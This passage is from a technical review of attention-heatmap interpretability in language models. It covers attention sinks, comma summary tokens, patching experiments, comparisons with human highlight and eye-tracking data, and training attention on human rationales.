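| full stop | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 7% |
| separator | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 8% |

The separator has four times the weight of "dull", but "dull" contributes more than seven times as much.

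Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data. The separator, the classification token, full stops and commas had large weights, as before, but their contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for everything else. A short $f(x)$ therefore offsets a large weight much more reliably for separators than for punctuation, so the contribution of a comma that looks dark in a BERT heatmap may not be small.

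Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of $f(x)$. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which a map of the weights doesn't show. This may partly explain why Modarressi and colleagues' improved version of attention rollout, which accounts for vector sizes, agreed much better with gradients.

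However, measuring a vector's length ignores its direction. If one word adds (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0), both look important even though they cancel out. A long vector may also carry information about grammar or topic that doesn't affect the sentiment label. And the method doesn't undo the mixing in earlier layers.

### Hiding or removing a sink

Leaving the sink out of the plot and rescaling the other weights, as many rollout plots do with the classification token, can make an inactive head look active. Suppose a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the separator, 0.01 on "dull" and 0.01 on the rest. After rescaling, "dull" gets half of the colour, although the head may be doing almost nothing. The caption should therefore include the omitted weight.

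Removing the sink from the calculation can be worse. The erasure test of Serrano and Smith sets one weight to zero and scales up the others. For the separator after "A dull film", this multiplies every other contribution by 2.5, so the term for "dull" grows from 0.90 to 2.25. The prediction may change a lot, and the separator will look important, even though the change comes from scaling up the other terms. Setting the separator's $f(x)$ to zero and keeping the weights changes the head's output by only 0.12.

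Xiao and colleagues found an extreme case of this. To save memory, they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book available to Llama-2-13B. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text to attend to, but their content hardly mattered.

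Deleting the start token before drawing a map is risky for the same reason. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start token always in first position. When they removed the token at test time, the sink disappeared and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so a map drawn without the token would describe a model that no longer works properly.

### Why sinks form

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 per cent of heads did so for ordinary text and 91 per cent for random tokens, so this attention sink depends little on the text's meaning. When every token in the text was the same, no head passed the threshold, because all positions had identical hidden states.

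An attention head scores each position it may attend to by taking the dot product of that position's key vector and the query vector of the position it is updating. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it still gets a high score. Its value vector is also short, so the head adds little to the position it is updating when it attends to the first token.

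The first token is a suitable attention sink because of its position. In a generative model, every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it can't contain a summary of the review, however dark it is on the heatmap. If no start token or instructions precede the review, the sink may fall on the review's first word. "Dreadful" could then be the darkest word in "Dreadful service, lovely food" merely because it comes first.

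Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the layers mix information between tokens. Too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread to other positions much more if the start token was missing. If they are right, larger models should have stronger sinks, and they found this in the Llama 3.1 family. The share of heads with a strong sink was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent with 70 billion and 78 per cent with 405 billion. Small models they trained on longer texts also developed stronger sinks than those trained on shorter ones.

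*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding content at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A single attention layer that solves this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token until the trigger appears. If it put noticeable weight on content words before then, it would have to shrink their vectors to almost nothing to keep the output at zero, and it couldn't output their average at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink somewhere. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task without a sink by using weights that needn't sum to 1. The proof covers a simple artificial task, but the apostrophe head in Gemma behaves much like the solution to that task.

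Different models may produce the sink through different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts of the model, including a learned bias in the queries and the way the first layer processes position. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks even though they lack some of these parts.

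### Models without sinks

If attention sinks let a head contribute nothing, a different attention function could make them unnecessary. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. They found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate:

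$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the weighted sum, $X$ holds the vectors at the positions the layer is updating, and $W_\theta$ is learned in training. If the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. With gating, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent on average, and from 83 to 4 per cent in one layer. The gated models also predicted text slightly better. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses such gates, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs the surplus attention.

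Maps of gated models should look much cleaner, with more of the colour on words. But the map also leaves out the gate. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "dull" and has a gate of 0.01, the map shades "dull" darkly even though it contributes almost nothing. In an ungated model, the large weight on the sink would at least have been a sign that the head was idle.

### Finding the sentiment at a comma

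Some punctuation marks that appear dark in a heatmap do contain information about sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found that language models store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma or full stop after it. They call this the summarization motif, and a mark that stores sentiment this way is a summary token.

To detect sentiment inside a model, they first needed the sentiment direction. They wrote short reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was ..., I ... it") and filled the gaps with either positive or negative words. In the simplest of their five methods, the direction at a given layer is the average vector at the positive adjectives minus the average vector at the negative ones:

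$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

The other methods included fitting a linear classifier and training a direction so that changing it would reverse the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2, cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 between a random direction and any of them.

A direction that separates positive from negative words may still play no part in the model's answer. Tigges and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the model on one text, saved its internal vectors, and put some of them into a run on a second text with the opposite sentiment. If the answer moves towards that of the first text, those vectors carried information that the model uses. They could also patch only the sentiment. If $u$ is the sentiment direction scaled to length 1, $h$ is the vector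 in the second run and $h'$ the saved one, the patched vector is

$$h + \big(u^\top (h' - h)\big)\, u$$

For example, if $u = (1, 0)$, patching $(2, 5)$ from $(-3, 1)$ replaces only the first number and gives $(-3, 5)$.

On pairs of phrases from SST, patching the best of the five sentiment directions in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed 53.5 per cent of the answers. Patching each of the four simpler directions reversed 12 to 17 per cent, and patching a random direction reversed 0.6 per cent. The sentiment direction therefore affects predictions, but the size of the measured effect depends heavily on the method.

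### The comma experiments

Tigges and colleagues studied commas using short stories about two people. One loves parties, the other hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model, Pythia-2.8b, should continue with "excited" or "nervous" depending on what the story said about John. The heads that mattered attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", even after attention was weighted by vector size, which already makes an attention sink unlikely.

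The researchers then patched in vectors from a story with the preferences reversed. They froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't attend elsewhere once the commas changed. The table shows how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words.

| What they patched | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The phrases about parties, including the commas | −75% |
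| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The two commas carried about as much of the information as all the words before them.

Full stops became more important as more text followed them. In another version of the stories, a full stop followed each preference, and the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after it. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. In a long review, the model may therefore rely more on the punctuation after an early opinion than on the opinion's own words.

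These stories are artificial, so Tigges and colleagues also tested real sentences from SST. They asked Pythia-2.8b for the sentiment of each sentence and kept those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, which made the starting accuracy 100 per cent. Then they removed the part of the vectors that lay along the sentiment direction:

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in the score difference |
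|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| All information specific to that comma | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions at every token | over 99% | under 1% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent accuracy, so accuracy could fall 50 points before reaching chance. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76 per cent of the above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at the commas led to a drop of 18 points, or 36 per cent. Replacing each comma's vector with the average comma vector (third row) lowered accuracy by about as much as the comma-only removal, so most of the information the model used from the commas seems to have been sentiment.

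The commas account for nearly half of the total effect when measured by accuracy, but only a quarter (18 of 71) when measured by the score difference. Sentences near the border between positive and negative may explain the gap, since a small change in score can give them the wrong label. Both figures are large for a punctuation mark, particularly as many of the commas didn't come at the end of an opinion. The figures apply only to sentences that contain commas and that the model got right at first.

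Ordinary words can also act as summary tokens. On the template reviews, GPT-2 collected the sentiment at the second "movie", near the end of the prompt. A neutral noun may therefore appear dark in a heatmap for the same reason a comma does.

### Full stops and question marks in three models

Models differ a lot in how much information they store at punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the vectors at all full stops and question marks to zero. If accuracy collapsed, these marks were necessary at that layer. They also tested whether the marks were sufficient, by setting all the other vectors to zero and checking whether accuracy stayed high.

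| Model | Layers | Layers where the marks were both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 24 | 1 |
| Gemma | not given here | 0 |

In GPT-2 these were the last five layers, where the question mark alone was enough. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the question mark is the last token of the prompt and a generative model normally produces its answer from the last token, so the information has to get there eventually. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

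Chauhan and colleagues also patched single full stops. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. GPT-2 was most likely to answer as if it had been given the second sentence when the swap was made at layer 4. DeepSeek also peaked at layer 4, at around 60 per cent, but the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer. So in some models a full stop can hold a whole fact at a particular depth.

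Gemma's result doesn't prove that its punctuation carries no information. Setting all other vectors to zero also removes the first token's vector, and a model that relies on an attention sink there might fail for that reason alone. The test also used a logic task, so a sentiment classifier built on the same model may behave differently.

### Shifting attention to see whether behaviour follows

If punctuation and function words help a model keep track of a text, more attention to them might improve its predictions. Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads, and measured how well the models predicted words in Wikipedia text.

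With the largest constant, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B got slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

Inserting new commas did help. At a distance of 80 tokens, commas placed roughly at clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the same number of random content words. Dangal and Shakya explain that a new comma gives the model an extra position where it can compute and store something, whereas extra attention only makes it draw more on vectors it has already computed. They conclude that function words matter for what their hidden states contain, not for how much attention they get.

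This fits the comma experiments, but their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The experiments measured the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. The random words were also placed at random, so part of the commas' advantage may come from their position. Heatmap readers can still use a narrower finding. In these models, a change that would have darkened every comma on the map mostly did not improve the predictions.

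### Deciding whether a dark comma is a sink or a summary

Suppose a classifier labels "The food was superb, as we told the waiter." positive and gives the comma a weight of 0.40. A second review with "dreadful" in place of "superb" serves as its twin. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that the commas stand at the same position. The comma can then go through these tests:

1. Multiply each attention weight by the length of $f(x)$ and see what share the comma keeps.
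2. Freeze the attention weights and set the comma's $f(x)$ to zero.
3. Replace it with the average for commas in many other reviews.
4. Replace it with the one from the twin review.

The table gives invented results for three kinds of comma. The original score is +3.0 and the twin's is −3.0.

| Test | Sink | Summary | Same content in every review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share after weighting by vector size | 3% | 50% | 50% |
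| Score with the comma set to zero | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Score with an average comma | +3.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Score with the twin's comma | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

A comma that keeps a tiny share and changes nothing in the other tests is a sink. If the score moves towards the twin's, the comma carries sentiment from the words before it, and its colour on the map reflects "superb" as much as the comma itself. The last column shows why the second test is not enough. That comma adds a fixed amount to every review's score, so setting it to zero changes the score even though it carries no information about this particular review.

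The last test is worth repeating with a comma from another positive review. If that comma moves the score as much as the twin's comma does, the model is probably reacting to a vector from another input and not to the vector's sentiment. Patching only along the sentiment direction is a stricter check.

The results may differ between heads and between layers. A comma can be a sink in one head and a summary in another. In GPT-2, the full stops in the logic questions mattered in the early layers, but by the last layers the answer depended on the question mark. A comma that looks like a sink in the last layer may have held the clause's sentiment a few layers earlier, before the model moved it elsewhere. Researchers should therefore patch a comma's hidden state at several layers, letting the rest of the model run normally, before concluding that the comma carries no information.

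## Human attention as the standard

When someone says that a heatmap highlights the wrong word, they may mean that the word had little effect on the prediction, or that a person would have marked a different one. Deleting words and patching hidden states can show whether the first claim is true. Checking the second requires a record of what people mark or look at. The two standards can easily conflict. If a model stores the sentiment of a clause at a comma, the comma affects the prediction, but almost no reader would mark it.

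### 15,000 maps drawn by people

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to annotate 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. The workers labelled each review positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment. Three people annotated every review, which gave 15,000 maps. (Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, had already published a crowdsourced dataset for such comparisons.)

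In a pilot, eight participants tried two procedures. In one, they read the review, chose a label, and then reread the review to mark words. In the other, they could mark words while reading. Agreement was slightly higher when people read first (73 per cent against 69), so Sen and colleagues used that procedure for the main study. It was a sensible way to get consistent marks, but the maps therefore show the reasons people gave after they had decided, not which words they looked at or which word decided the label.

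People also disagreed about the reasons. One reviewer complains that the chicken seems microwaved but recommends the place for a quick meal. One of the three annotators labelled this review positive and marked "go for it", another labelled it negative and marked "otherwise look elsewhere", and the third chose neither label. A network that gave "for" a large weight here would match one annotator's marks but not another's.

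The page for WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset*, collected by Sen and colleagues, shows another review that begins "Food is good, but service terrible". Annotators had to give it a single label, so their marks can't serve as a standard for an aspect classifier, which needs separate maps for food and service. Annotators also differed in how much they marked, from only the strongest words to whole sentences.

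### How close the networks came

Sen and colleagues compared these maps with those from three kinds of network: an LSTM with attention that reads from left to right, one that reads in both directions, and a rationale model, which selects some words and then classifies the review from those words alone.

Their first measure, behavioural similarity, is the probability that a word the person marked has a larger attention weight than one the person left unmarked. It is 0.5 for random weights and 1 for perfect agreement. The ranges below cover the three sets of human maps.

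| | 50-word reviews | 100-word reviews | 200-word reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network and one person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional network and the words all three people marked | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| One-directional network and one person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Rationale model and one person | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |
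| Accuracy, people | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, bidirectional network | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, one-directional network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, rationale model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On short reviews, the one-directional network was only two points less accurate than the bidirectional one, but its heatmaps were not much closer to human marks than random weights would be. Someone judging the two networks by their heatmaps would expect a far bigger difference in accuracy.

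The reason may be that a left-to-right network's hidden state at "not" has no information about the words that follow. Attending to a later position, where the hidden state covers the whole phrase, could work better than attending to the words a person would mark. Sen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the heavy attention to full stops in the left-to-right LSTMs of Mohankumar and colleagues.

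The human scores are lower than one might expect. On 50-word reviews, people marked 10 to 12 words on average, and a score of 0.73 means that two people had six or seven marked words in common. A person's map contains only marked and unmarked words, so many pairs of words tie, and each tie counts half. A network's weights hardly ever tie, so a network can score higher than a person. For this reason, 0.75 is not a ceiling, and the bidirectional network's closeness to it does not show that the network is almost human.

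The second measure compares word classes. It takes as many of the network's top words as the person marked, works out what share are nouns, adjectives and so on, and correlates these shares with the human ones. Random words already reach a correlation of 0.85 on short reviews, so Sen and colleagues adjust for that:

$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \frac{\text{network's correlation} - \text{random correlation}}{1 - \text{random correlation}}$$

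The one-directional network's correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.54 after the adjustment. The bidirectional network's correlation is 0.91. On 200-word reviews, the two are nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.36.

The third measure counts words whose sentiment is opposite to the review's label. In negative reviews, people marked one positive word for every five negative ones, a ratio of 0.20, and the bidirectional network's ratio was 0.19. The one-directional network's ratio was 2.28, so it highlighted more than twice as many positive words as negative ones. Judging by its maps, this network would seem broken, but it classified 91 per cent of these short reviews correctly.

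### Comparatives, prepositions and conjunctions

Sen and colleagues also list how often each word class appears among the words that all three people marked and among the bidirectional network's top words. The published shares for the whole text add up to 0.32, while the other two columns add up to 1, so the last column here divides each whole-text share by 0.32 to make the columns comparable.

| Word class | Marked by people | Chosen by the network | All words, rescaled |
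|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 23.7% | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| Comparative adjectives | 0.21% | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| Adverbs | 13.0% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Comparative adverbs | 0.70% | 0% | 0.43% |
| Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions | 2.7% | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Coordinating conjunctions, such as "but" | 0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

Sen and colleagues conclude that people and the network both favour comparative adjectives, which may be true, but the evidence is thin. The shares come in steps of about 0.07 per cent, which suggests each column covers roughly 1,430 words. If so, the counts of comparative adjectives are three for people and two for the network. The difference for comparative adverbs is a little more solid, at ten against none.

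The figures for function words are more useful. People marked prepositions about three times as often as the network did, presumably because they marked phrases like "go for it" as a whole, so colour on "for" is not peculiar to machines. Coordinating conjunctions show the opposite pattern. The network chose about 14, but the three people never all marked the same one. People know that "but" changes the balance of a sentence, yet they don't mark it when asked which words show the sentiment, so its absence from human maps is no evidence that a classifier should ignore it.

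### Eye movements

Eye tracking records what people look at while they read, so it doesn't rely on reasons they give afterwards. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses two sets of recordings. In the first, from the ZuCo corpus, 12 people read 400 sentences from SST. In the second, seven people read 392 sentences from film reviews and Twitter. For each word, the recordings give the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on the word) and how long they lasted.

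Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier that applies attention directly to word vectors. An LSTM layer would have made the classifier more accurate, but they left it out because it changed the attention weights significantly. Their results therefore come from the most favourable case for a heatmap, a model in which each weight belongs to one word.

In ZuCo, about half of the four words with the largest attention weights were also among the four that people looked at most. In the other set, the overlap was about 40 per cent. Choosing four words at random from a 19-word sentence would give an overlap of about 21 per cent. In "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", the model's attention weights were concentrated on "mesmerizing", and readers spent a third of their reading time on it.

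But "mesmerizing" is also the longest word in the sentence and probably the rarest, and people look longer at long or rare words whatever they mean. The study's correlations also need careful interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues averaged their absolute values. A sentence where the model ranked the words in the opposite order to the readers would therefore count as agreement. By this measure, even random weights had a correlation of about 0.2 with the model's attention.

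They also tested whether the weights differ between right and wrong predictions. Six statistics, such as the range and the skew, showed almost no significant difference. These statistics describe only the shape of a map, not which words get the most weight, so the result shows at most that an uneven map is no more trustworthy than an even one.

In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tried to separate sentiment from ordinary reading. Using the same SST recordings, they compared total reading time per word with several predictors. One was the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that uses word frequency and predictability but not sentiment. Another was attention flow, the second of Abnar and Zuidema's methods, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and calculates how much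 can pass through. The small networks in the table were trained from scratch, with a relevance score for each word.

| Predictor | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 |
| Rarity of the word | 0.64 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 |
| Small self-attention network, relevance | 0.43 |
| Small convolutional network, relevance | 0.26 |
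| BERT, average of last-layer heads | 0.11 |
| The same after training on sentiment | 0.03 |

A list of word frequencies predicts reading time about as well as BERT's attention flow. Training BERT to classify sentiment left the correlation between its attention flow and reading time at 0.63, so the correlation depends little on the task. The last-layer attention weights, which many heatmaps show, hardly correlate with reading time.

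The recordings may contain little that is specific to sentiment. According to Zhao and colleagues, the ZuCo participants read normally and had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences.

Brandl and colleagues then fed the words to a sentiment-trained BERT one at a time, in the order of each ranking, to see how quickly the right label became probable. The small networks' relevance scores worked best, although they resembled human reading much less than attention flow did. Putting the rarest words first was worse than a random order, even though word rarity had a correlation of 0.64 with reading time, which suggests that a ranking can closely resemble human reading and still be of little use to the classifier.

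Newer studies also suggest that the result depends on the layer examined. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) reports that encoders correlate best with eye movements in their first layer, while generative models usually do so in the middle and upper layers. Its later analyses use the layer with the highest correlation in each model. That makes sense for studying reading, but when a layer is chosen because it resembles human attention, the resemblance can't also count as a success for its heatmap. A review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), also describes results that vary across layers, measures and tasks.

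In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times in five languages from the internal vectors of language models. Early layers were best at predicting early measures of reading, which they take as a sign that these measures reflect features such as word form and sentence structure. Surprisal, a single number for how unexpected a word is, predicted total reading time better than the vectors did. If so, the time a reader spends on a word reflects how hard it was to read more than its sentiment.

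*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) fits a regression from many attention weights to readers' backward eye movements, rather than comparing maps directly. A good fit shows that the weights contain information about reading, but it doesn't show that any single heatmap looks human, because the way the weights are combined is itself fitted to the eye movements.

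### What resemblance is good for

The best reason to want heatmaps that resemble human attention is that people have to use them. A restaurant manager skimming hundreds of reviews wants to see the complaints highlighted, and a map that highlights commas is useless for this even if it accurately shows what the model relied on.

Human marks can also help to find spurious cues, which are words that correlate with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of argument classifiers, which tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of how arguments work. *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis* (2019) describes a spurious cue in restaurant reviews. In its training data, reviewers often use "small" to complain about a place. Given "A small area makes for quiet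 place to study alone", the classifier concentrates on "small" and wrongly predicts negative. Few people would read "small" as a complaint there, so the mismatch is a good hint about where to start testing.

A mismatch is only a hint, though. The one-directional network of Sen and colleagues constantly produced mismatches, yet its predictions were nearly always right. If a model does use a spurious cue, a faithful map should look wrong to a person, so scoring maps by their resemblance to human marks would penalise the map that exposed the cue.

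There is also no single human attention map to compare a model's with. Two people who marked the same short review had little more than half of their marked words in common, and where a reader looks depends more on word length and rarity than either person's marks would suggest. Sen and colleagues accept earlier findings that attention is not faithful, and claim only that bidirectional networks can give explanations that resemble human ones.

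The words that convince a person are not always enough for a model either. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) gives a classifier only the passage a human annotator selected from a medical report, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Some passages led to wrong predictions, so the study tried filtering out those with low scores before training on the rest.

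### Readers who correct the map

People also tend to replace what a map shows with their own opinion. In the experiment with random colours, Schuff and colleagues invited participants to comment on their ratings. One participant saw that the full stop at the end of "Room was amazing." was red, but rated its importance to the model only 3 out of 7 because they didn't understand why a full stop would matter.

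Across all participants, words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than other words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people answer an easier question, namely which words they would have found important themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find out whether a model relies on punctuation, because readers may discount a correct map that surprises them.

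A later experiment with 60 new participants and importance scores from a real model did not reproduce the sentiment effect, so the size of that effect is uncertain. It did reproduce the effect of word length, as did a German study in which 25 people judged colours for a fact-checking task. Participants also gave higher ratings as the English experiment went on, even though the colours stayed random. Two colleagues may therefore read the same map differently if one has already seen more maps than the other.

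### Training attention on human marks

Since people prefer maps that look right, researchers have trained networks to produce them. The usual method adds a penalty for the distance between the attention weights and some target weights:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification loss} + \gamma \times \text{distance}(\alpha, \hat\alpha)$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the target, and $\gamma$ sets how much matching it matters.

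Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested a closely related method on film reviews in which people had marked the sentences that supported the label. They used two convolutional networks, which process short runs of neighbouring words, to give each sentence a weight. One network learned the weights through ordinary attention. The other set each weight to its estimate of the probability that a person would mark the sentence.

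The network with human guidance reached 90.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.5 for ordinary attention and 86.0 without sentence weights. The test set had 200 reviews, so the gain over ordinary attention amounts to three reviews, and the scores come from the best of several training runs. The difference was much clearer to human judges, who compared the top three sentences from the guided and ordinary attention networks on 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They thought the guided network's sentences supported the label better in 43 per cent of cases and the ordinary network's in 20 per cent, and rated the rest equal. Ordinary attention chose more sentences about the plot, but judges still preferred its choices to random sentences by 57 per cent to 16.

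Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks got wrong. The guided network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. There were at most 20 such reviews, so this pattern is tentative. If it holds more widely, a person checking the guided network's mistakes would see convincing evidence for the wrong label and have less reason to look again. The highlighted sentences may have caused the mistakes, but the study didn't test this by removing them.

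Human marks may need converting before they make good attention targets. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had five students mark 200 reviews for each of six aspects of beers and hotels, such as aroma and cleanliness. They trained a model to turn yes-or-no marks into graded attention weights, then used these to guide learning on tasks with few labelled examples, where a network is least likely to learn the useful words by itself.

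### "Uncomfortable" and "cute"

Tang, Lu and colleagues get their targets without human marks. They start from an ordinary aspect classifier and repeat these steps for every training sentence, up to five times:

1. Find the word with the largest attention weight, and stop if the weights are too even for any word to stand out.
2. If the prediction is right, put the word on a list of useful words. If it is wrong, put it on a list of misleading words.
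3. Replace the word with a mask and run the classifier on what is left.

After each round they also train the classifier further on the masked sentences. In "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick", with the aspect "place", the first word masked is "small" and the second is "crowded". The classifier then attends to "quick" and wrongly predicts positive, so the target attention weights are 0.5 for "small", 0.5 for "crowded" and 0 for "quick". A final round of training penalises attention weights that differ from these targets.

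The idea is to make the network learn from rarer opinion words that common ones would otherwise overshadow, and it seems to work. The TNet-ATT classifier improved from 76.06 to 77.62 per cent on laptop reviews and from 80.32 to 81.53 per cent on restaurant reviews. Training for the same number of extra rounds without the targets made almost no difference.

Two test sentences show what happened to the maps:

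| | "Uncomfortable", said of a folding chair | "Cute", said of waiters, with "food" as the aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.0056 | 0.1090 |
| Weight after | 0.2940 | 0.0062 |
| Prediction before | neutral (wrong) | positive (wrong) |
| Prediction after | negative (right) | neutral (right) |

"Uncomfortable" occurs in only two training sentences, so the first classifier plausibly failed to learn it. "Cute" occurs mostly in positive training sentences. In both cases the new map looks better to a person and the new prediction is right, but the weights may not be what corrected the predictions.

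The experiment doesn't show that. The retraining changed the rest of the network along with the weights, as it did in the case where "between" lost its colour. The new network may have a better vector for "uncomfortable" and might get the sentence right even with the old weights. Swapping the weights between the old and new networks would separate the two explanations.

The method also assumes that the word with the largest weight has the greatest effect on the prediction, which Tang, Lu and colleagues call a fact. In erasure tests from the same year, Serrano and Smith found many cases where removing the top item did not change the prediction. The gain in accuracy shows that the assumption produces helpful targets on average, but not that it holds for a given sentence, so the maps still need testing.

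### Newer targets

*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) uses the effect of deleting a token as the target for attention. Its method, AttCal, deletes tokens at random, with a higher chance for those with large attention weights, and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves. It then adjusts the attention layers to give more weight to tokens whose deletion moves the vector a lot.

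Liu compared AttCal with ordinary attention and two earlier ways of supervising attention, SANA and DAS, all in RoBERTa. Three annotators picked the three most important tokens in each of 100 SST-2 sentences. The overlap score divides the number of tokens shared by the model's top three and the annotators' three by the number of distinct tokens across both sets, so sharing two of three gives 2/4, or 0.5.

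| Method | Overlap with people | Accuracy, SST-2 | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy from the top 5% of tokens, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.43 | 90.38 | 86.28 | 70.8 |
| SANA | 0.52 | 85.27 | 82.64 | 73.4 |
| DAS | 0.57 | 90.18 | 88.32 | 75.6 |
| AttCal | 0.68 | 91.33 | 88.68 | 77.9 |

With SANA, the attention maps became more like human attention, but the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 fell by about five points. AttCal improved both the resemblance and the accuracy. Training that makes attention more human-like can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method.

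AttCal's overlap with people is also more informative than it would be for a network trained on human marks, because AttCal was not trained on the words people choose. The last column is consistent with this, since the tokens AttCal ranks highest account for more of the prediction by themselves. However, the human standard somewhat favored AttCal. Liu told the annotators to pick content words, and function words only if they clearly altered the sentiment, so a model that really did rely on a comma would have scored lower.

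Other recent studies still train on human marks. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) marks a token as important if at least half of the annotators chose it, trains attention to match, and presents the tokens with the most attention from the classification token as the model's reasons. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) finds that such training makes maps more plausible without lowering accuracy. This helps people who want readable maps, but it raises doubts about reading them as explanations. If the weights can move towards human marks while accuracy stays the same, the classifier may not depend much on how attention is distributed.

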